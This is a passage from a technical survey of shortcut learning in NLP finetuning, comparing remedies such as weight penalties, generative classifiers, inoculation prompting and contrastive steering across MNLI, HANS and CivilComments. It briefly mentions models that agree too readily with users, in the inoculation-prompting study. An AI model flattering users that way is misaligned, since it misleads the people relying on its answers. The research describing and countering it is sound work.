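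To measure how easy a feature is to extract, they imagine sending somebody a list that states whether each text has the feature. The receiver already has the texts. The sender transmits the list in blocks, and before each new block both sides train the same classifier on the blocks already sent. The cost in bits is

Σ −log₂ p(correct entry),

where p is the probability that the current classifier gives to the correct entry. An entry costs 1 bit if p is 50% but only about 0.014 bits if p is 99%. A feature that the classifier learns quickly is therefore cheap to send.

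Lovering and colleagues first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network with no pretraining. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1 (290 bits), the network ignored the shortcut even if only 0.1% of its training data were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched (about 398,000 bits), the network kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

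They then finetuned pretrained models to recognize grammatical sentences in 20 artificial data sets. In one, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each data set, they found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to perform almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the smaller this share was (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa). When the core feature was easier to extract, models could learn it even from data in which the shortcut always gave the right answer.

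This fits the results on HANS. BERT and RoBERTa represent who did what to whom, but word overlap is probably easier for them to extract, and a small sample of MNLI contains almost no examples where word overlap predicts the wrong label. On COPA, the model could already do most of the task after eight examples, so a shortcut was less useful.

It also suggests why a prompt helps so little. The prompt leaves the training data unchanged and starts from the same pretrained network, so to help, it would have to make the core feature easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues did not test this, because all their pretrained models had classifier heads. They also caution that a correlation doesn't prove that ease of extraction determines which feature a model uses.

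### Classifiers that model the whole input

Prompt-based and classifier-head finetuning both train a model to predict the label from the text, so a shortcut that predicts the label is enough to lower the loss. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It learns how probable each text is given a label, and then chooses the label that maximizes

p(text | label) × p(label).

This is different from a generative language model that reads a text and writes the label, which still predicts the label from the text.

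Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a small language model from scratch on CivilComments, placing a marker for "toxic" or "non-toxic" before each comment. To classify a new comment, they ran the model once with each marker and added up the log-probabilities of the words. Since the model has to predict every word, it can't lower its loss much by learning the shortcut alone. The table compares three ways of training the same network.

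| What the model learns to predict | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference unless the model also had to use the label. Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the gradients, which measure how strongly each example affects the model's weights during training. Examples that fit the shortcut soon had little effect on an ordinary classifier, but they kept affecting the generative classifier because it could always improve its prediction of the words.

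The gain on CivilComments may again have little to do with the identity shortcut. About 89% of the training comments are non-toxic, so a model that labeled every comment non-toxic would probably beat the generative classifier's average accuracy of 79.8%. The generative classifier must be flagging many harmless comments as toxic, which would raise accuracy on toxic comments and so help the worst group. For text, Li and colleagues also leave out p(label), which treats the two labels as equally common and may act much like class balancing. In their comparison, class balancing with an ordinary classifier reached 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% on average.

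They also found no general advantage for the generative method in simulations. It did better on conflicting examples when the core feature was consistent, but worse on both kinds of data when the core feature was noisy.

Asael and colleagues had earlier tried generative classifiers on natural language inference. Their model predicts the premise from the hypothesis and a label:

p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(premise | label, hypothesis) × p(label | hypothesis).

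A cue in the hypothesis would enter through the last term. They set this term to one third for every label, so that the hypothesis alone can't favor any label. The table shows BART's accuracy on SNLI, where the hard pairs are those that an earlier hypothesis-only model got wrong.

| Training | All test pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| Generative classifier | 70.8% | 73.2% |
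| Generative, then finetuned to predict labels | 86.3% | 82.2% |

The purely generative model had almost no gap, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier even on the hard pairs. Much of its training went into predicting words that don't matter to the label. In an annotated version of SNLI, people marked fewer than 21% of the words in the premise as relevant to the label. A version of the model designed to ignore word overlap scored only 51% to 58% on the three parts of HANS. Asael and colleagues suspect it scored poorly because the paired sentences in HANS share nearly all their words, whereas those in its training data often share only one or two. Finetuning the generative model to predict labels recovered most of the lost accuracy on SNLI and brought back part of the gap.

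## Can regularization or clearer instructions keep finetuning from learning the shortcut?

Finetuning on a small sample of MNLI pushes a model toward answering "entailment" whenever two sentences contain the same words. One response is to limit how far finetuning can move the model from its pretrained state. Another is to tell the model which feature to use, because either the core feature or the shortcut can often explain the labels in a small sample.

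### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues treat the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new task. An existing remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to the old task. Identifying those weights would require samples of the pretraining text, so Utama and colleagues penalize changes to all the weights equally:

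L = α × L_FT + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here L_FT is the usual cross-entropy loss, θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ_i* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used λ = 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Their product is 0.05, so at each step the penalty pulls a weight back by up to 5% of its distance from the pretrained value.

The balance between the two terms, α, rises during training:

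α = 1/(1 + e^(−0.01(t − t₀))),

where t is the current step and t₀ is 60% of the total number of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, α would be about 0.002 at the start, 0.05 at step 300, 0.5 at step 600 and 0.98 at the end. The penalty therefore dominates early on, and the labeled examples count for more later. In a run of only 200 steps the shift is much milder, from 0.23 to 0.69.

The table compares this method with ordinary prompt-based finetuning and with freezing, which leaves the lower layers of the model unchanged. All the finetuned models used 512 examples per label. Scores for QQP and PAWS are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

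| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With the penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
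| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty raised scores on the challenge sets by five to eight points and lowered scores on ordinary data by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HANS, it raised the finetuned model's score from 54.8 to 60.2, closing about 69% of the gap to the zero-shot model's 62.6. It closed about 34% of the gap on PAWS and 36% on Scramble.

The 69% is less impressive than it looks because the zero-shot model wasn't very good at HANS. With the penalty, the model answers "entailment" about 20 percentage points more often when that is right than when it is wrong, compared with 10 points after ordinary finetuning and 25 zero-shot. All three challenge sets improved, and Utama and colleagues found similar results with other prompts and training lengths, so the five-point gain on HANS is less likely to be luck. The benefit was largest at around 32 examples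 per label and on HANS's lexical overlap pairs.

Freezing all but the top six of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers brought performance on HANS almost back to its zero-shot level. However, it lowered performance on MNLI by nearly eight points and hurt performance on Scramble more than ordinary finetuning did. Freezing fewer layers helped on PAWS but not on HANS.

No single rule for freezing layers works, and research on image models suggests one reason. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread across layers. Earlier layers tend to pick up the shortcut and later ones to lose the core feature, so the best layers to freeze depend on the dataset and the type of network.

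### Keeping words close to their pretrained meanings

A similar penalty works much better when the shortcut is a single word, even with a classifier head. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) planted such shortcuts by removing training examples, so that every remaining Amazon review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. In Jigsaw, a set of online comments, every remaining comment with "people" was toxic.

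They then checked which words RoBERTa represented most similarly to the planted ones. Before finetuning, the nearest neighbors of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterward they included "disappointing" and "flawed", so the model was representing "movie" much like a word that expresses a negative opinion. The same thing happened with a correlation that was already in the data. In film reviews where 92% of the examples with "Spielberg" were positive, finetuning changed the name's neighbors from "Goldberg" and "Zimmerman" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

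Chew and colleagues tried four ways to limit this drift:

- **Frozen model:** train only the classifier head.
- **Constrained outputs:** penalize changes in the direction of each word's representation, measured by cosine distance.
- **Constrained weights:** penalize the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as Utama and colleagues did, but without a changing balance.
- **Prompt-tuning:** freeze the model and train only the classifier head and some extra input vectors, which act like a prompt but don't correspond to real words.

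In the table, "biased" means accuracy on test data with the planted correlation. "Robust" means accuracy on texts that contain a planted word but come from data without the planted correlation, so they include both aligned and conflicting examples.

| Method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
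| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Constrained weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Last layer retrained on unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Whole model trained on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Constraining the weights recovered about 90% of the robust accuracy lost to the planted correlation on Amazon and 96% on Jigsaw, where full recovery would mean matching the model trained on unbiased data. It also beat last-layer retraining, even though that method used data without the correlation.

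The difference from HANS probably comes from what the model learned in pretraining. Nothing in pretraining gives "movie" a strongly negative meaning, and the model can learn sentiment from the many training reviews that lack the planted words. On HANS, the pretrained model had little ability for a penalty to preserve. Chew and colleagues state that their methods assume a pretrained model free of the shortcut. They also found smaller gaps with RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, a newer model of similar size, than with BERT.

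The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. On the Amazon dataset, Chew and colleagues found that increasing it greatly improved robust accuracy and barely lowered biased accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can measure only biased accuracy, and so has little reason to use a strong penalty.

### Trimming the changes after finetuning

Developers can also finetune freely and undo part of the change afterward. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtract each pretrained weight matrix from its finetuned version and use singular value decomposition to break the result into simple components, ordered by size. They then add only the largest components back to the pretrained weights.

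They tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and on four data sets, including MNLI and CivilComments. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced the shortcut gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The smallest reduction was on MNLI. Keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked less well on CivilComments.

Trimming needs no group labels, but choosing how much to keep requires them. Sun and Troitskii report the setting that reduced the gap most for each model and data set, so the results look better than a developer without group labels could expect. Trimming also moves the model partway back to its pretrained state, and they can't determine how much of the benefit comes from that rather than from removing the shortcut.

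Trimming was compared with LoRA, a common method that limits the number of components in the update from the start of training. On CivilComments, LoRA models had almost the same gap as fully finetuned ones. Restricting the form of the update is evidently not enough if the model can still fit the shortcut within that restriction.

### When the examples fit two rules

Regularization relies on the pretrained model's tendency to use the right feature. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature a model uses when more than one fits its examples. They gave GPT-3 models 16 labeled examples in the input, without changing any weights. In one case, the examples labeled 1 were positive film reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could refer to sentiment or to topic.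 The models' labels for positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews then showed which feature they had used.

The two models were Davinci, the original GPT-3, and Text-Davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both relied much more on sentiment than on features such as length or punctuation. On MNLI, however, Davinci relied more on word overlap than on entailment.

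Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the intended feature by adding an instruction, using meaningful label words instead of 0 and 1, explaining each example's label, or replacing half the examples with ones that fit only the intended rule. The table shows how often the models followed entailment rather than the shortcut on MNLI.

| Change to the input | Davinci, overlap | Text-Davinci-002, overlap | Davinci, negation | Text-Davinci-002, negation |
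|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 61% | 58% | 65% |
| Instruction | 38% | 71% | 52% | 80% |
| Label words | 29% | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| Explanations | 45% | 66% | 45% | 78% |
| Conflicting examples | 55% | 73% | 50% | 73% |

Against overlap, conflicting examples worked best for both models. Against negation, an instruction worked best for Text-Davinci-002, and nothing helped Davinci. (A score near 50% may mean that the model was guessing, not that it was weighing the two features equally.)

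Instructions had less effect when the model strongly preferred a different feature. When told to label reviews by their final punctuation mark, Text-Davinci-002 still followed sentiment 85% of the time, down from 99%. A preference for sentiment is usually helpful, but an instruction would have just as little effect if the model strongly preferred a shortcut.

### Naming the intended feature during finetuning

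Instructions may have more influence when the model's weights can change. Researchers tested this in 2026 by finetuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages in which two features always occurred together. For example, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. The model had to answer "X" or "Y", and its answers on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned to classify by language rather than by type of text.

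The study covered 37 features, including writing style, planted words and whether the passage contained a lie. These gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), giving 1,326 contests.

They found that a single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of the outcomes:

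average log-odds in favor of feature A over feature B ≈ s_A − s_B

If feature A has a strength of 8 and feature B has a strength of 3, the model should favor A by a log-odds of 5, or about 150 to 1. Strengths estimated without a given pair still predicted that pair's winner 92% of the time. Language and spelling tricks were among the strongest features, and lying and harmful advice were among the weakest.

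The researchers then named one feature in the prompt and told the model to ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, this made the finetuned model rely more on the named feature. It also usually helped when the model had previously favored a different feature, although the model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. With a 27-billion-parameter model, naming also worked for harder features such as lying.

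Naming a feature in the instruction hardly affected probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations. The instruction barely changed how the model represented the passage, so a probe that averaged activations over the passage had little new information to use. Finetuning, unlike probing, can change how the model uses that representation to produce an answer.

The researchers also added examples in which the two features disagreed and labeled them according to the weaker feature. The number of such examples mattered, not their share of the training data. This fits the evidence from QQP, where removing 228 question pairs noticeably lowered accuracy on PAWS.

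The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and they put the chance that their overall account is right at around 80%. AI systems carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers are most concerned about the passages, because a language model wrote most of them and they were only spot-checked.

### Naming the shortcut instead

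Developers can also ask the model to use the shortcut during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. They reversed this correlation in the test data.

When the training prompts included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and the test prompts did not, the model relied on the shortcut much less. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the pattern in the training data, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

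This method requires knowing the shortcut and describing it accurately. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, did much worse. The wording can matter too. In a separate experiment on models that agree too readily with users, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as though the user's solution were right. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. They suggest testing instructions on the model before finetuning and choosing one that strongly produces the unwanted behavior. For the restaurant reviews, how strongly an instruction did this had a 0.90 correlation with how well it later worked in finetuning.

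### Turning a description into a training loss

An instruction added to the training prompts may stop working when developers remove it. In September 2026, Gao and colleagues, whose Llama and Qwen models had shortcut gaps of more than 50 points on HANS, proposed using written descriptions to change the loss itself. Their method, contrastive prior steering, presents each training example in three ways: alone, with a description of the right rule, and with a description of a misleading one. The correct answer is the same each time. The loss is

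L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the correct answer in the three versions. The minus sign trains the model to find the correct answer less likely when the prompt recommends the misleading rule. Because L₋ has no upper limit, training could keep lowering the total by making that answer ever less likely. Gao and colleagues guard against this with a small γ of 0.1 and a cap on the size of each update. At test time, the model sees neither description.

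The first test of contrastive steering used an artificial task with 200 examples, such as f(13, 17) = 15. The examples fit two rules, adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. The descriptions specified which number to use, and the model had to learn the arithmetic from the examples. On new pairs where the two rules disagree, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35% of the time after ordinary finetuning. With contrastive steering, it followed whichever rule the description favored at least 96% of the time. When the right description was added to the training prompts without changing the loss, the model followed the described rule only 54% and 52% of the time for the two rules. Those figures rose to 76% and 81% when the test prompts also included the description, so its absence at test time was part of the problem.

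Training on all three versions with the usual loss gave 60% and 84%, which suggests that the minus sign matters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully explain why the benefit lasts without the descriptions.

The method also raised the average F1 score on toxic and non-toxic comments in Jigsaw, from 0.76 to 0.86 for Llama. But this gain may have little to do with the identity shortcut. The description included instructions to prioritize catching all toxic content as well as not to judge by identity terms, and the score was 0.85 with a ten-word description that said only that insulting or attacking people is toxic.

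The word-overlap test is more informative. Gao and colleagues finetuned both models on 1,000 MNLI examples. The right description told the model not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and the misleading one recommended doing so. In the table, "description in prompt" means the right description appeared only in the training prompts.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
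|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Description in prompt | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrastive steering | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Description in prompt | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive steering | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

Contrastive steering raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs by five to eight points, with almost no loss elsewhere. Both models still had a shortcut gap of about 50 points, even though the descriptions named all three kinds of overlap that HANS tests.

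## What do the remedies cost in ordinary test accuracy, and how do they compare?

Contrastive steering changed accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most half a point, but many other remedies lower it by a point or two, and a few by much more. Some loss is expected, because a model that ignores the shortcut no longer uses information that helps on ordinary test data. The rest comes from side effects that a better method can sometimes avoid.

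### Why ignoring a shortcut can lower accuracy

Because aligned pairs make up 90% of the 1,000-example data set, a model that uses only word overlap has an in-distribution accuracy of 90%. A model that ignores overlap and gets 85% of each group right has no shortcut gap, but its overall accuracy is five points lower. If a remedy lowers accuracy on aligned examples by one point, it has to raise accuracy on conflicting ones by nine points to keep overall accuracy the same.

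Real models usually combine the shortcut with the core feature, and losing the shortcut can then cost more. Suppose that in every group the core feature is clear in 70% of the pairs and unclear in the other 30%. Two models both get all the clear pairs right but treat the unclear ones differently:

| On unclear pairs, the model... | Aligned | Conflicting | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs |
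|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Uses word overlap | 100% | 70% | 97% | 85% |

Removing the shortcut costs 12 points here. No method could avoid this, because overlap is the only evidence available on the unclear pairs.

For the kind of overlap that HANS tests, the unavoidable loss in test accuracy should be tiny. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, entailments with full overlap make up only about 0.55% of MNLI's training pairs. If the test data are similar, a model that got all such pairs wrong would lose about half a percentage point, and any larger loss would have to come from other pairs.

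Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found that the strong bias toward "entailment" appears only when overlap is complete. They finetuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI. On non-entailment pairs, it scored 13% when the premise contained every word of the hypothesis and 83% when it contained at least 80% of them but not all. (Labeling errors in SNLI may explain part of the first figure.) The bias reversed at low overlap. When the premise contained some of the hypothesis's words but fewer than 20%, BERT got 97% of non-entailments right and only 56% of entailments. Three remedies that improved results on HANS barely reduced this second bias. This may partly explain why remedies for HANS lower ordinary test accuracy so little, since they leave much of the overlap shortcut in place.

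The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid on QQP, a dataset of Quora question pairs. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a simple classifier that saw only overlap features. It labeled almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly and was more than 80% confident in the right answer for 53% of them, compared with 12% of MNLI's pairs. All three remedies they tried on QQP made BERT worse at recognizing duplicate questions in ordinary test data.

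### Costs that come from the method

Subsampling can also reduce accuracy because it discards data. Equalizing MultiNLI's groups removes more than 95% of the pairs, and a model trained on so few would probably do worse regardless of their balance. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers need to compare a model trained on the balanced subset with one trained on a random subset of the same size.

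Reweighting keeps every example but has a milder form of the same problem, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. A standard formula for the effective number of examples is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is each example's weight. For the balanced weights in the 1,000-example data set, this is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. Subsampling the same data leaves 200.

One way to reduce this loss of accuracy is to train on all the data first and then on the harder examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) finetunes BERT on all of MNLI, then continues on the examples that a much simpler model never learned or learned and then forgot. When Rajaee and colleagues repeated this with a second set of 66,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 29% to 56% on the non-entailment half of HANS, but fell from 99% to 92% on the entailment half and by 1.5 points on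 MNLI. Non-entailment accuracy still reached 50% without the 782 non-entailment pairs that had full overlap, so most of the gain did not depend on pairs like those in HANS.

The accuracy lost with a single method can also vary widely between studies. Four teams tried a product of experts (a main model trained alongside a weak, shortcut-based one) with BERT on MNLI. MNLI accuracy fell by 1.1 points in Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller's *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025), by at most 1.2 in Ravuru and Srivastava's study, by 1.6 in Utama and colleagues', and by 4.2 in Rajaee and colleagues'. Rajaee and colleagues' weak model was TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT that reads the whole text. It can probably solve many examples without relying on shortcuts, and the main model then learns less from those too. Their version raised accuracy on HANS non-entailments by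 33 points but lowered it on entailments by 27.

Some of the largest losses in accuracy bring no benefit. Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining only BERT's last layer on their automatically discovered groups lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Korakakis and colleagues used the same technique with different groups and lost only half a point, but gained ten points on HANS.

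### Lowering confidence without discarding examples

Utama and colleagues designed an alternative to the product of experts, called confidence regularization. It lets the model learn from every example but makes it less certain about those the shortcut can solve:

1. Train a simple classifier on overlap features alone. For each training example, record β, the probability that it gives to the correct label.
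2. Finetune BERT in the ordinary way and record its probability p for every label of every training example.
3. Replace each p with p^(1−β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Finetune a fresh copy of BERT to reproduce these new probabilities.

Suppose that, for the pair "the black cat chased the mouse" and "the cat chased the mouse", the first BERT gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and the other two labels 8% and 2%. This pair is also easy for the overlap classifier, so β is 0.8. The new probabilities are 48%, 30% and 22%. For a conflicting pair with the same original probabilities and a β of 0.1, the new ones are 87%, 10% and 3%. The order of the labels never changes, so the final model still learns the right answer to the easy pair, but it is less likely to become very confident because of overlap.

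The table shows accuracy for BERT over five runs per method, except in the MNLI column, which uses one typical run per method. In PAWS, duplicates are the aligned examples and non-duplicates are the conflicting ones.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 61.1% | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
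| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

On MNLI, confidence regularization matched the product of experts on HANS without lowering ordinary accuracy. Most of the gain came from subsequence pairs (up 14 points) and constituent pairs (up 9), while lexical overlap pairs rose by only one point. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two halves of HANS, so the remaining shortcut gap is unknown.

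Part of the gain also has little to do with the shortcut. Training a second BERT on the first one's unmodified probabilities, without steps 1 and 3, raised the HANS score to 64.4%.

The trade-off remained on QQP. Confidence regularization lost less ordinary accuracy than the product of experts, but it also improved accuracy on the conflicting pairs much less, and it left a gap of 71 points on PAWS. Utama and colleagues suggest that QQP has too few examples where the shortcut fails. When they added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data. The method therefore works better when the training data includes counterexamples.

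In FEVER, the model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, but certain phrases in the claim give away the label. An earlier method, a form of data balancing, reweights the training examples to weaken the link between these phrases and the labels. It raised accuracy on a challenge set from 57.9% to 61.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points. Confidence regularization reached 60.5% on the same challenge set and raised ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points.

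### Mixing in features from harder examples

In July 2025, Korakakis and colleagues proposed interpolated learning, which changes the model's internal representations of the training examples. It first trains TinyBERT on the task and treats the examples that TinyBERT gets wrong as likely to conflict with a shortcut. During the main training, each example i that TinyBERT got right is paired with a random example j that has the same label and that TinyBERT got wrong. The model then learns from the mixture

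z = (1 − λ) × (representation of i) + λ × (representation of j),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. On average, a quarter of the mixture comes from the harder example. An entailment with high overlap might take on some features of one with low overlap, so overlap becomes a less reliable guide to the label. Both examples have the same label, so the label of the mixture is never in doubt.

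Korakakis and colleagues compared this method with older ones, running each five times with BERT. On CivilComments, "minority" means accuracy on examples that go against the usual pattern.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 84.4% | 72.3% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 83.7% | 69.8% |
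| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% | 52.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 71.9% | 89.8% | 52.7% | 84.2% | 67.2% |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

Interpolated learning had the best challenge scores and lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point or less. The drop was larger on FDCL18, a data set of tweets labeled for abuse, where average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.8% but minority accuracy rose from 35.6% to 61.2%. The other methods lowered average accuracy on FDCL18 by 5 to 12 points.

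Korakakis and colleagues also tried eight larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. These models gained four to seven points on HANS, about half as much as BERT did. As in the 2020 paper, the HANS scores combine both halves of the dataset.

### Prompt-based finetuning on balanced data

All of these methods used a classifier head. Rajaee and colleagues came closer to testing data balancing and prompt-based finetuning together. They finetuned BERT with the usual prompt on 16 to 512 MNLI examples per label. One set of samples kept MNLI's natural mix. For the other, they divided pairs into four levels of overlap (full, at least half, less than half, and none) and drew equally from each level for every label. Both sets were the same size, so discarding data can't explain any difference in results.

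| Examples per label | MNLI, original | MNLI, balanced | HANS, original (entailment / non-entailment) | HANS, balanced (entailment / non-entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 42.0% | – | 57.5% / 53.1% | – |
| 16 | 45.6% | 44.1% | 73.2% / 34.4% | 95.6% / 9.3% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 99.4% / 1.1% | 69.8% / 35.1% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 48.0% | 99.9% / 0.1% | 95.7% / 7.7% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 53.2% | 100% / 0.1% | 86.8% / 15.8% |

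With 512 examples per label, balancing reduced the shortcut gap from 100 points to 71. But most of the reduction came from answering "entailment" less often for both entailments and non-entailments. The model trained on balanced data gave that answer for 86.8% of entailments and 84.2% of non-entailments, so it could barely tell them apart. The zero-shot model separated them better, with a difference of about 11 points. The results were also erratic. Balancing made the gap larger with 16 examples per label, and with 512 the non-entailment score had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across three runs.

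Balancing lowered MNLI accuracy at every size, by as much as eight points. One likely reason is that half the pairs in each balanced sample had either full overlap or none. Such pairs are rare in MNLI, so the model had fewer examples of the kind that make up most of the test. Balancing could instead equalize the labels within each level of overlap while keeping each level as common as it is in MNLI. But a sample of 1,536 pairs would then contain only about nine with full overlap, perhaps too few for the model to learn anything from them.

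BERT was also a weak model for this experiment. With the same prompt and number of examples, RoBERTa-large scored 84.3% on MNLI in Utama and colleagues' 2021 study. A stronger model might make better use of balanced examples.

### The two remedies side by side

The table lists results for both remedies. In the rows on replacing a classifier head, "before" is the score with a classifier head on the same amount of data. In the other rows, it is the score without the listed change.

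| Study | Change | Model | Training examples | Measure | Before → after | Change in in-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 405 swapped and passive pairs added | BERT | 393,000 | HANS | 57% → 65% | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Original and generated pairs filtered | BERT | Nearly twice MNLI | HANS | 54.4% → 67.7% | −0.7 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Groups reweighted | BERT | 206,000 | MultiNLI worst group | 66.4% → 64.8% | −1.6 |
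| Ravuru and Srivastava | Last layer retrained on balanced groups | BERT | 269,000 | CivilComments worst group | 59.0% → 71.8% | −1.6 |
| Utama and colleagues, 2021 | Prompt replaces classifier head | RoBERTa-large | 1,536 | HANS | 52.6% → 54.8% | +2.9 |
| Utama and colleagues, 2021 | Prompt replaces classifier head | RoBERTa-large | 1,024 | PAWS (F1) | 26.8 → 29.6 | +1.2 |
| Utama and colleagues, 2021 | Weight penalty added to the prompt method | RoBERTa-large | 1,536 | HANS | 54.8% → 60.2% | −1.6 |
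| Rajaee and colleagues | Balanced data used with a prompt | BERT | 1,536 | HANS | 50.0% → 51.3% | −8.2 |

The sizes of these changes are a poor basis for ranking the remedies because the studies differ in their models, sample sizes and measures. The balancing studies mostly used BERT and hundreds of thousands of examples, while the prompt studies used one or two thousand, usually with a larger model. Samples that small contain almost no counterexamples to learn from.

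Even the baselines differ between papers, which makes the results hard to compare. BERT with ordinary finetuning on MNLI scored about 52% overall on HANS for Ravuru and Srivastava, 54% for Wu and colleagues, 61% in the 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues, and 64% for Rajaee and colleagues. This 12-point range is about as large as the biggest HANS gain in the table. Training length doesn't seem to explain it, since Rajaee and colleagues reached 64% after three epochs and training for 20 added only two points.

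### The comparison that is missing

No study seems to compare the two remedies on the same shortcut with the same model and amount of data. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* combines prompts with balancing. It uses zero-shot prompts to identify the shortcut's value in each labeled example, then trains a classifier to perform equally well across the resulting groups. This could save developers the work of labeling groups, but it doesn't test whether finetuning with a prompt reduces reliance on the shortcut.

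A matched study would need four versions of the same model, all finetuned on the same number of examples:

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
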